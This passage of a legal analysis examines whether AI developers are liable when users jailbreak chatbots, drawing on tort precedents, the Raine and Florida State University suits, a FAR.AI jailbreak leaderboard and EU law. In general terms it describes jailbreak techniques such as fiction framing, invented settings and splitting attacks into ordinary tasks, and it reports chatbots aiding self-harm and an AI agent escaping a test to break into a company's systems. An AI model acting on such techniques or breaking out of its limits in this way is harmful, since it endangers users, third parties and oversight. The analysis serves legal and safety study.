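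The claims against Boeing are an even closer parallel, because Boeing did not screen anybody. The plaintiffs said it should have built a cockpit door that kept hijackers out. Boeing replied that the hijackers were not the door's intended users. Hellerstein rejected this argument because the intended user of a locked door is the person who wants it to stay shut. If a claim failed whenever the person who broke through was not an intended user, no maker of doors and locks could ever be liable.

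The same reasoning rebuts a developer's claim that its safeguards were never intended for jailbreakers. However, Hellerstein was writing about passengers and pilots, whom Pennsylvania's strict liability law protected as people with a stake in the door. He distinguished them from "casual bystanders", a group that might include the neighbour in the theft case.

Boeing had also cited an old Virginia case in which a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch and derailed part of a train. The railway was not liable because nobody had tampered with that type of switch in more than forty years of use. No AI developer could claim a similar record for its safeguards.

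Hellerstein ruled only on whether the lawsuits could proceed. He did not decide whether anyone had been careless, and he left the defendants free to argue later that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause.

### Reckless driving and a phone app

Users can also misuse a product without meaning to hurt anyone. Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, once had a Speed Filter that printed the user's speed on a picture. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (Wardlaw, 2021), the parents of two young men who died in a crash in Wisconsin alleged that many users thought the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. One of the men had opened the filter shortly before the crash, and the car had reached 123 miles an hour.

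The parents said that Snap, the company behind the app, knew or should have known about this belief. They cited news articles, an online petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three other accidents. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents alleged that the warnings did not work. The federal appeals court quoted a Wisconsin rule that manufacturers must foresee "all reasonable uses and misuses" of their products. It let the case continue, but it was ruling on Snap's immunity under Section 230, a federal statute, and did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

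The Supreme Court of Georgia directly addressed foreseeability in *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (Colvin, 2022). A woman driving at 107 miles an hour hit Wentworth Maynard's car and severely injured him. According to the complaint, she had just told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 miles an hour so she could post it on Snapchat. A lower appeals court had ruled that a manufacturer's duty does not extend to people hurt by someone else's intentional and wrongful misuse of its product.

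The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It held that Georgia law contains no blanket exception for intentional or wrongful misuse. Who was using the product, and how, matters only as evidence of whether the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the particular risk. The court also explained that, for legal cause, a "probable" result is one that is "not unlikely", and its likelihood need not exceed 50%. That would help a plaintiff in a jailbreak case, since most jailbreak attempts fail.

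In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, Goldman criticises the Georgia ruling for exposing every internet service to possible liability when criminals inevitably misuse its tools. The worry is reasonable, because almost any general-purpose service with millions of users is likely to be used for some crimes. The court's test reduces the problem somewhat, since a foreseeable risk creates only a duty to take reasonable care in choosing a design.

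The Snapchat cases also differ from most jailbreak cases in a way that helps developers. The plaintiffs alleged that Snap's design encouraged people to speed. A developer that trains its model to refuse is discouraging the misuse, so the plaintiff has to argue that the developer did not discourage it well enough.

### Amazon and a known danger

The most recent major precedent comes from Washington State. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using sodium nitrite they had bought on Amazon. Their families sued the company for negligence. In 2024 a state appeals court ruled for Amazon, holding that suicide was a superseding cause.

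In *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (Whitener, 2026), the Washington Supreme Court reversed that ruling on February 19 and reinstated the trial court's refusal to dismiss the suits. It held that suicide was not automatically a superseding cause, and that a jury should decide whether it was a foreseeable result of selling the chemical.

The appeals court had relied on a 1930 case about a man who killed himself after a taxi injured him. The Supreme Court contrasted this with a later case about a hospital that already knew of a patient's suicide risk. A hospital has to guard against suicide in such a patient, whereas suicide is not a usual danger of bad driving. This distinction is close to the reasoning behind section 449.

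The families alleged that Amazon was like the hospital because it knew of the danger. They said bereaved parents had been contacting its customer service since 2018, Congress and a federal regulator had written to it, and one supplier had withdrawn the chemical while Amazon kept selling other brands. They also alleged that Amazon's website recommended other items that could help with a suicide. In a separate opinion, Justice González compared these recommendations to putting the items together on a shelf and thought they might amount to more than negligence.

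Amazon objected that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse a seller must hear about before it has to stop selling a product. The majority answered only that the case was at an early stage and that Amazon could still raise misuse as a defence. This leaves a problem for AI developers, who receive reports of misuse on nearly every subject and can't withdraw a model each time. Unlike a shop, however, a developer can block one kind of answer and leave the rest of the product on sale.

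A federal court had earlier rejected the families' theory and ruled for Amazon in a similar case, *McCarthy*, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). The court reasoned that the label warned of the danger and that the buyers had chosen the product because it was dangerous, so a better warning would have changed nothing. The law firm Reed Smith attacked the 2026 decision in *Scott if that isn't superseding cause then we don't know what is*, arguing that the buyers had researched, planned and carried out their own deaths.

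Developers can make the same point about jailbreakers, some of whom work for hours. It has some force when the person who planned the act is also the one harmed, but much less when the victim is a stranger who planned nothing, like the neighbour in the theft case.

### How broadly each court described the risk

These courts were mostly deciding whether a case could go forward, so they assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The table paraphrases each court's description of the risk.

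| Case | Risk the court considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Arcadian* (1999) | A bombing like the one at the World Trade Center | Dismissed |
| *September 11*, airlines (2003) | A hijacked plane crashing and killing people on the ground | Could proceed |
| *September 11*, Boeing (2003) | Intruders taking over a cockpit | Could proceed |
| *Lemmon* (2021) | Users speeding because of the app's design | Could proceed; only immunity decided |
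| *Maynard* (2022) | Users of the Speed Filter driving dangerously fast | Could proceed |
| *Scott* (2026) | Vulnerable buyers using the chemical for suicide | Could proceed |

In the fertiliser case, the only one that ended in dismissal, the court described the risk by reference to a particular historic event. That description may not have decided the case. A judge who already thinks liability would be unfair can choose a narrow description to explain the result, and the court said plainly that fairness mattered.

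The defendant's control and recent warnings explain the results at least as well. In the cases that went forward, the defendant either still controlled the service or had designed the part that allegedly failed, and most of the plaintiffs could point to similar recent incidents. An operator of a hosted chatbot is in a weak position on both counts. It can still win by showing that it took reasonable care, but it will have trouble persuading a judge to dismiss the case just because the user was a criminal.

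### Raine v. OpenAI

The misuse defence has already come up in a lawsuit about a chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in a state court in San Francisco. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company never stopped the conversations.

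In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI blamed the death at least partly on Raine's misuse and on unforeseeable or improper use of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Raine got around some refusals by saying that he was writing a story. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him the idea by telling him that it could discuss suicide for fiction. If a jury believes this, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the method was highly extraordinary, as CACI 1245 requires. A distressed teenager who follows a chatbot's suggestion is also very different from an attacker searching for a weakness.

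OpenAI's acknowledgement that safety training can degrade in long conversations also weakens the defence. It suggests that heavy use, which the company surely expected from some customers, may have degraded the safeguards. But OpenAI published the statement after Raine's death, and foreseeability depends on what it knew or should have known before then. The parents would need earlier evidence, such as internal tests or the flagged messages.

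An answer filed in court only states the defendant's position. At trial, OpenAI would have to prove its misuse defence, and the parents would have to prove that a defect or a lack of care helped cause their son's death. The Washington ruling on Amazon does not bind a California court, though the parents can cite it against an argument that suicide always ends a company's liability.

### The Florida State University suits

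The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University concern a crime against other people. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reports that a victim's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where an attack would have the most victims. She claims that the company "knew this would happen" (Martin, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*, 2026).

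Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1. It was the first suit by a state over ChatGPT's alleged failings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The state says OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning of its dangers, and accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the widow's suit by saying that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to IBTimes UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'*. In federal court that autumn, Law360 reported, the company argued that the shooting was a third party's crime, that OpenAI could not have known what the gunman planned, and that ChatGPT is not a product.

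The claim that OpenAI could not have known is persuasive about this man's attack on this campus, but much less persuasive about the possibility that some user would ask for help with a mass shooting. OpenAI's later safety tests have a category for severe violence, but because they came after the shooting, they are only indirect evidence of what the company expected in 2025.

The fertiliser ruling is probably OpenAI's best precedent. The company can say that it supplied general information, that the gunman combined it with a weapon from somewhere else, and that he alone decided to kill. The plaintiffs can cite the September 11 ruling in reply and argue that OpenAI ran the service throughout the conversations and could have refused to answer, as an airline can refuse to let someone board.

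Since these suits do not concern a jailbreak, OpenAI can't say that the gunman defeated its safeguards, which is one of its excuses in the Raine case. But it can argue that none of his questions, taken individually, called for a refusal. A plaintiff in a jailbreak case would not face that argument, because the model would have refused the plain request.

The arguments reported in autumn 2026 were OpenAI's case for avoiding liability, not a judge's findings. If the court follows the reasoning in the Georgia and Washington decisions, it will leave foreseeability to a jury. It could instead decide as a matter of law that OpenAI owed the victims no duty, in which case a jury would never consider foreseeability.

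### What terms of use can do

Companies' terms of use almost always forbid the behaviour that later leads to a lawsuit. These terms help a developer show that a use was misuse, give it grounds to close an account, and can strengthen an argument that the user was partly at fault. A contract may also limit what the user can claim from the company, although courts do not enforce every such limit and people under 18 can often cancel their contracts.

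Terms of use can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to them. Neither the robbed neighbour nor the widow in Florida agreed to the terms governing the attacker's account.

Banning a behaviour also does not make it unforeseeable. If anything, a rule against bypassing safeguards is evidence that the company expected people to try. Snap's pop-up message telling users not to "Snap and drive" shows that somebody at the company had thought of the danger.

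The trial judge in *Maynard* took a view much more favorable to Snap, ruling that the driver's breach of the terms and disregard of the warning broke the chain of causation. The first appeals court did not review that ruling because it had already held that Snap owed no duty. If other courts adopted the trial judge's view, a company could protect itself from almost any misuse claim by writing a longer list of forbidden uses. That would be hard to reconcile with the Georgia Supreme Court's refusal to make a blanket exception for wrongful use.

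### Section 230 and the meaning of "product"

Before a case reaches a jury, a developer may try to end it with one of two arguments. One is based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information provided by someone else. In *Lemmon*, the court found that the law did not protect Snap, because the parents' claim was about the company's own design. They could not have sued Snap for publishing other users' pictures of speeding.

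A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection than a social network does, because the model composes the answer and a company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the harmful content. The developer could reply that the user's prompt dictated the answer, or that the answer's substance came from other people's writing in the training data. A jailbreak slightly strengthens the first reply, because the user has worked hard to shape the output. Even so, a claim that the safeguards were badly designed is close to the kind the court allowed against Snap.

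The other threshold argument, which OpenAI made in Florida, is that a chatbot is not a product. If courts accept it, the misuse defence in CACI 1245 matters less, because it is a defence to product liability claims. Superseding cause and foreseeability would still matter, since they apply to negligence generally. In the Georgia case, the Maynards got around the dispute by suing only for negligence. Georgia's strict liability statute covers "personal property sold as new property", a phrase that fits a phone app poorly.

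## Is a model that yields to a jailbreak defective?

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the injured person still has to prove that it was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a design-defect claim against a chatbot company, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The Raine complaint treats ChatGPT's lack of effective content safeguards as a design defect, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

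In the invented theft case, the neighbour could argue that the failure itself is evidence of a defect, that the answer departed from the intended design, or that the design was unreasonably dangerous.

### Inferring a defect from the failure

Plaintiffs ordinarily have to identify a specific defect. But under Section 3 of the Restatement, often called the malfunction theory, a jury may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not "solely the result of causes other than product defect".

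The thief's prompt was a cause other than a defect, but it may not have been the only cause. If a sound safeguard would have blocked the prompt, the theft required both the prompt and a weak safeguard, so the word "solely" permits the inference of a defect. But the neighbour has to show that a sound safeguard would have blocked the prompt.

The other condition is harder to meet. Working airbags don't go off on a clear road, so a defect is a natural explanation when an airbag does. But AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined by December 2025, so a successful jailbreak alone is weak evidence that a model is worse than it should be. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) discusses the rejection of the malfunction theory where the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. OpenAI's statement that jailbreaks are endemic would help the company here, although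 it hurts the company on foreseeability.

A recent appeal limits the malfunction theory further. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026), a woman said that the airbags of her 2002 Ford Explorer had gone off for no reason and made her crash. The car had been through three owners, several accidents and 14 years of use. The court held that she could not use the theory, because the car still existed and her experts could inspect it. She argued that the airbag computer had failed to record the crash and that this was as bad as losing the evidence, but the court pointed out that her own expert had recommended taking the computer apart and nobody had done so.

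A developer will usually still have the jailbroken model, so under *Coates* the neighbour would probably have to get access to it through the court and test it. It may not help him that nobody can read a defect directly from the weights, since an expert can still run prompts. He would have a better argument if the company had deleted that version of the model. However, *Coates* is a prediction about the law of the Virgin Islands, and courts elsewhere disagree about whether the product must be unavailable. Some reject the wording of section 3 altogether. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, Hecht wrote that section 3 does not accurately restate Texas law.

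Other parts of *Coates* favour the neighbour. The court counted misuse by third parties against the inference only because misuse, like wear or a bad repair, may introduce a defect after the sale. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the thief can't have created the weakness he used. The court also said that the inference is more speculative once a product has left its maker's control. It contrasted this with a negligence case in which a flour barrel fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, where the defendant had controlled the barrel throughout. A hosted chatbot is more like the barrel than the car, because it stays under its maker's control.

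### Breaking the developer's own rules

Developers publish rules about what their models should refuse. The neighbour could argue that these rules are the intended design and that the chatbot had a manufacturing defect because it departed from them. If that argument succeeded, the company's careful testing would be no defence.

The company can reply that the trained model is the design, and that the person who jailbroke it used the same weights as everyone else. Unlike a bottle with a hairline crack, which differs from the others on the line, a model that yields to a jailbreak is identical to the copies that never received the prompt. This seems the better reading of current law, since a flaw in every copy is normally a matter of design.

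The neighbour could treat each answer, rather than the model, as the manufactured item. Most answers to harmful requests follow the rules, and the one the thief received did not. The Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, has written a model bill that moves in this direction. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) treats harmful outputs as "the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them. But no legislature has to adopt the bill, and it leaves the existing categories of defect in place.

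Another objection, on policy grounds, is that if every breach of a developer's rules were a defect, a company that published strict rules would be liable more often than one that promised nothing. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this problem the "perfection tax". He would disregard the developer's stated intent and ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to eliminate all risk, so a single failure would not automatically count as a malfunction.

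### Consumer expectations and safer designs

Geistfeld's question comes from the older of two tests for defects, the consumer test, which dates from the Restatement of 1965. The newer risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits, often by looking at a safer alternative design the maker could have used. According to *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), courts often combine the two, and the consumer test has proved durable. The paper suggests that most AI developers would find the alternative-design test easier to pass, but that those who ignore even basic available precautions can expect little sympathy.

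Consumer expectations are hard to apply to jailbreaks. The consumer in the theft case was the thief, and the chatbot gave him what he wanted. A court could look instead to ordinary customers, but most have probably never thought about how long a safeguard should withstand an expert. They may expect a chatbot to resist a prompt copied from social media. Warnings are also a problem, because the neighbour never saw the company's warning. If a warning could lower everyone's expectations, the company might protect itself by admitting in small print that its safeguards are poor.

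The risk-utility test is more promising because it allows a product to be compared with alternative designs. The Restatement's version covers risks that another design could have "reduced or avoided", so the alternative does not have to be perfect. Lawyers still dispute whether the plaintiff must prove an alternative or may offer one as evidence, as CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* explains. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), which gives the defence side's view, lists feasible alternative design among the requirements that still limit claims against AI companies. Six months later, FAR.AI published a comparison that plaintiffs could use to meet that requirement.

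### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models of four developers in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some disguise a request, some invent a setting for it, and others press the model after its first reply. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

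They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests openly state a harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions written to have little or no legitimate use. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tested the rest on 24 requests and then on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for a subject.

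| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The cost is what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. They also estimated what an attacker who wants a single reliable jailbreak would pay in each subject. Roughly,

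cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. On this estimate, a jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $206 with Grok and $581 with Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a much lower figure of $24 for Grok's weakest subject, also cyberattacks, because it uses the simple average. Both methods rank the models the same way, and the ranking is more informative than the prices, which assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

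The results show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to break this way than the other two models, but finding no working jailbreak in 1,000 tries doesn't prove that none exists. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations worked, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of finding none in 1,000 tries. With 100 million possible combinations, that rate would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

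The automatic grading probably made the counts too low. Compared with human graders, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. A jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would therefore score about 73% on average, just under the cut-off.

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help from a model with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with publicly described defences that competitors already use, including filters on requests and answers, monitors on a model's reasoning, and detectors on its activations. They present it as a minimum, so a model that meets it may still be insecure.

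### Did Google and SpaceXAI have a feasible alternative?

The comparison is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because all four models were on the market at the same time and faced the same attacks, and two of them resisted. Those two relied on different defences. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model answered. OpenAI's service blocked very few of the chemical ones at that stage, leaving the model to refuse them.

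A plaintiff could also compare Google's and SpaceXAI's safeguards for biology with the same companies' safeguards for other subjects. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on either Gemini or Grok. Both companies' services blocked most of the plain biology requests in advance, but none of those about cyberattacks. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says this suggests that the companies could have hardened the other subjects but had not done so. Gleave says this is partly because developers started with biology and safeguards take about a year to get ready. Biology may also be easier to safeguard, because the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer there than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

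The evidence is weaker when the attack in the lawsuit differs from those in the test. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies each reply and adjusts the next prompt, because they cost too much to run at this scale. AISI's testers did not exclude adaptive attacks, and they found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. If the thief had used a combination of public techniques, the neighbour could point to two competitors that would probably have refused him. But if he had spent a week adapting his prompts, the leaderboard would not show that any competitor would have done better.

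Timm and colleagues also didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, which a court applying the risk-utility test would need to know. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Scale Labs and Artificial Analysis both score models on their tendency to produce harmful content and on how often they refuse harmless requests. A plaintiff's expert would want both kinds of results for the same model versions.

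The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, either. A jailbreak can make a model less competent. Gleave cites one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, but newer work found almost no loss in the latest models. The missing check matters less in a lawsuit than in a test, because the neighbour's empty account is evidence that the answer worked.

Timing could help some defendants. The best safeguards took more than a year to develop after Anthropic and OpenAI introduced layered defences in mid-2025, so a developer sued over a model from early 2025 could fairly argue that its competitors had not finished building the alternative. By July 2026 that argument was much weaker for a company of Google's size. The Minimal Standard is also not a settled industry norm. FAR.AI wrote both the standard and the test, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier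 AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them.

### Weighing the cost of a stronger safeguard

Judge Learned Hand put the comparison of risks and precautions into a formula in a 1947 case. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this to AI, with B as the cost and effort of building filters, guardrails and human oversight. It describes "brittle" safeguards as an unreasonable design choice when more robust ones were feasible. B should also include the cost to honest users whose requests the safeguard wrongly refuses.

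Suppose, with invented figures, that jailbreaks of the company's chatbot lead to 20 thefts a year, averaging $500,000 each, or $10 million in total. A second classifier would prevent 15 of them and cost $2 million a year to run. It would also wrongly block one million of the billion harmless requests the chatbot receives, costing users an average of $2 each time. Widening the classifier's safety margin would prevent three more thefts but block another four million harmless requests.

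| Step | Losses prevented | Running cost | Cost to honest users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the classifier | $7.5 million | $2 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Widen its margin | $1.5 million | $0 | $8 million | −$6.5 million |

On these figures, the company should have added the classifier, and the design without it looks defective. Keeping the narrower margin was reasonable, even though a wider one would have stopped more thieves. Assessing the two steps together would obscure this difference, because their total cost of $12 million exceeds their total benefit of $9 million, and the company could use that comparison to justify taking neither step.

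The result depends on what thieves do after a refusal. FAR.AI worries that attackers will look for a weaker model. If half of the thieves stopped by the classifier used a competitor's chatbot instead, the classifier would prevent only $3.75 million in losses, slightly less than its $4 million cost. A court should be wary of this argument, since every developer of a weak model could cite the other weak models and none would have to improve.

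Very large harms are even harder to include. Suppose the model also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. That adds $10 million a year to the expected losses, and if the wider margin cuts this by 15%, as it does with thefts, it is still not worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same 15% cut is worth $15 million, which easily justifies the wider margin. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell which figure is right.

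### Imperfect locks and useful knowledge

Developers can argue that a jailbroken model has no flaw that a better product would lack. Somebody with enough skill and time can open any lock, and we don't call a lock defective because a burglar drilled through it. The abilities an attacker gains access to also make the model valuable. Gleave points out that a program that hides malware deep inside a computer is not very different from an ordinary hardware driver. A model that can't write that kind of program will be worse at writing drivers. On this view, the "safer design" is a less useful product.

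Refusals can also leave people less safe. The Cognitive Revolution describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, OpenAI had to use a model with downloadable weights, because the closed models refused to help analyse the attack.

The argument about locks is weaker than it seems. A buyer has no complaint if a thief drills through a good lock, but does have one if a lock opens with a trick from a popular video and other locks at the same price don't. FAR.AI's result for Grok is closer to the second case. Random combinations of public techniques broke Grok about once in every 16 tries and did not break two of its competitors.

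A dangerous ability also doesn't excuse a poor safety device. *Coates* cites an earlier case in which a court let a jury decide whether the blade guard on a nearly new power saw was defective. The saw's ability to cut wood also made it dangerous to fingers, but the complaint was about the guard. Similarly, the neighbour can argue that the company should have better controlled access to the chatbot's knowledge of computer security, without arguing that the chatbot should know less.

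This reply is stronger when a safeguard can tell harmful requests from useful ones. FAR.AI asked outside experts to check whether its technical questions had little legitimate use. The experts mostly agreed that they did for biology, nuclear materials and cyberattacks, but agreed less often for chemistry and explosives. Refusing questions that experts agree have little legitimate use does little harm to honest users. But an attacker can also split a cyberattack into ordinary programming tasks, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1. A safeguard that blocked every such task would also block a lot of normal work, so a claim of defect would be much weaker in that case.

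Software security offers another way to avoid demanding perfection. All large programs have flaws, so companies rate the flaws by severity and fix the worst first. Ferreira (2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks, based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A court could use the same criteria, although the Forum's members have an obvious interest in how jailbreaks are rated.

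Gleave used to argue that attackers would always have the advantage. After a decade of research on the problem, he now thinks defenders can win at stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful request over many messages. He still believes that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, and he is pessimistic about knowledge that has both good and bad uses. If he is right, developers will find it harder to excuse an easy, general jailbreak by saying that no defense is perfect.

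### Fixing a known weakness after release

A safeguard that was reasonable at launch may become inadequate once someone publishes a way around it. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller may have to warn people after the sale if it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. Sharkey concludes that AI developers can't test a model before release, write up the results and then ignore the risks that emerge in use.

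A duty to warn does not fit jailbreaks well. Attackers would be the people most interested in a detailed warning, and the neighbour could have done little with one. A fix would have protected him. A carmaker has to find every owner and persuade them to visit a garage, but the developer of a hosted chatbot can change it for everyone at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it.

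The neighbour may not need section 10 at all. Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as of the time of "sale or distribution", and a company that runs a chatbot supplies it again every day. He could argue that the relevant date is the day the thief used it, when the company already had the researcher's email about a similar prompt. No established rule requires a court to accept this, but it would be odd if a company could keep supplying a model with a known weakness because nobody knew of it at launch.

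A fix still takes time, and a rushed one may block many honest users, so the law could hardly require every fix within a day. Severity ratings would help determine how long is reasonable. Developers disagree widely about urgency. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered serious, one developer replied that they were "not on our roadmap", while another gave the same kind of finding its highest priority.

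The Future of Life Institute's model bill would have courts consider whether a developer monitored its model after release, accepted reports of harm, and updated or withdrew the model in time. It would also require developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could treat missing records as evidence against them. These rules would reduce the incentive that Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect developers have to avoid liability by not learning about jailbreaks.

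None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. A developer that knows this, and knows it won't be able to fix the model after release, has more reason to test thoroughly beforehand or to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

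## What do European and American statutes say about misuse of AI?

American judges have to apply rules made for cars, locks and power saws to jailbreaks, while the European Union addresses misuse directly in two statutes. The AI Act sets duties for developers and lets authorities fine them, and the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. In the United States, a Texas law largely protects developers from liability for other people's misuse, but some senators want Congress to do nearly the opposite.

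### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider (usually the developer) intends. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, lists where to find that purpose, including in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

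A provider can narrow the intended purpose by writing stricter instructions, which makes more uses count as misuse. Whether that misuse was foreseeable doesn't depend on the instructions.

The definition matters mainly because of Article 9, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety parts in certain products. Providers of these systems must evaluate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Read literally, though, the article requires measures only against risks identified in its first step, which covers intended use. One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties) adds that providers should not have to train the system further to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. This is a large concession, because safety training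 is one of the main defences against jailbreaks.

Article 15 is more relevant, as it requires high-risk systems to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against inputs designed to make a model err. A jailbreak seems to be such an input, but a developer could object that a model that correctly answers a forbidden question has made no error. The person who wrote the prompt also usually has an account, so he is "unauthorised" only if authorisation depends on how he uses it. The article fits prompt injection better, because a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is plainly a third party to the recruiter's system.

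Under the EU AI Act, a general chatbot is not normally high-risk in itself. The main duties for the leading models are in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. In effect, these companies must try to jailbreak their own models, but the Act does not specify how well the models must resist.

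| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
| Ban on "nudification" | AI systems in general | December 2, 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 15 | Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15 | Systems that are high-risk as safety parts of products, such as toys | August 2, 2028 |

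EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* also gives August 2, 2025 as the start of the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. The European Union set the last two dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late.

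The law firm Paul Weiss notes in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* that the Act creates no express right to damages, although people affected by a banned practice may ask a national court to stop it.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of damage caused by their defective products, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that first reach the EU market on or after December 9, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which excluded that day, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". Member states must put the Directive into national law.

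A chatbot released earlier stays under the previous directive, from 1985, unless an update substantially modifies it. Where other safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or change the hazard. Putting a much more capable model into an existing chatbot might qualify, but a patch that blocks one jailbreak would not.

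OpenAI's argument in Florida that a chatbot is not a product would fail under the Directive, which counts software as a product even if customers reach it only over the internet. A recital specifically names AI systems. But the Directive does not count information as a product, so a developer could argue that the harm came from the content of an answer, as it might from a chemistry book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed a harmful health tip.

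The injured person can reply that she is complaining that the safeguard, which is software, failed when it ran, not that the answer was inaccurate. This seems the stronger position, but no court has yet had a chance to apply the new Directive to a chatbot.

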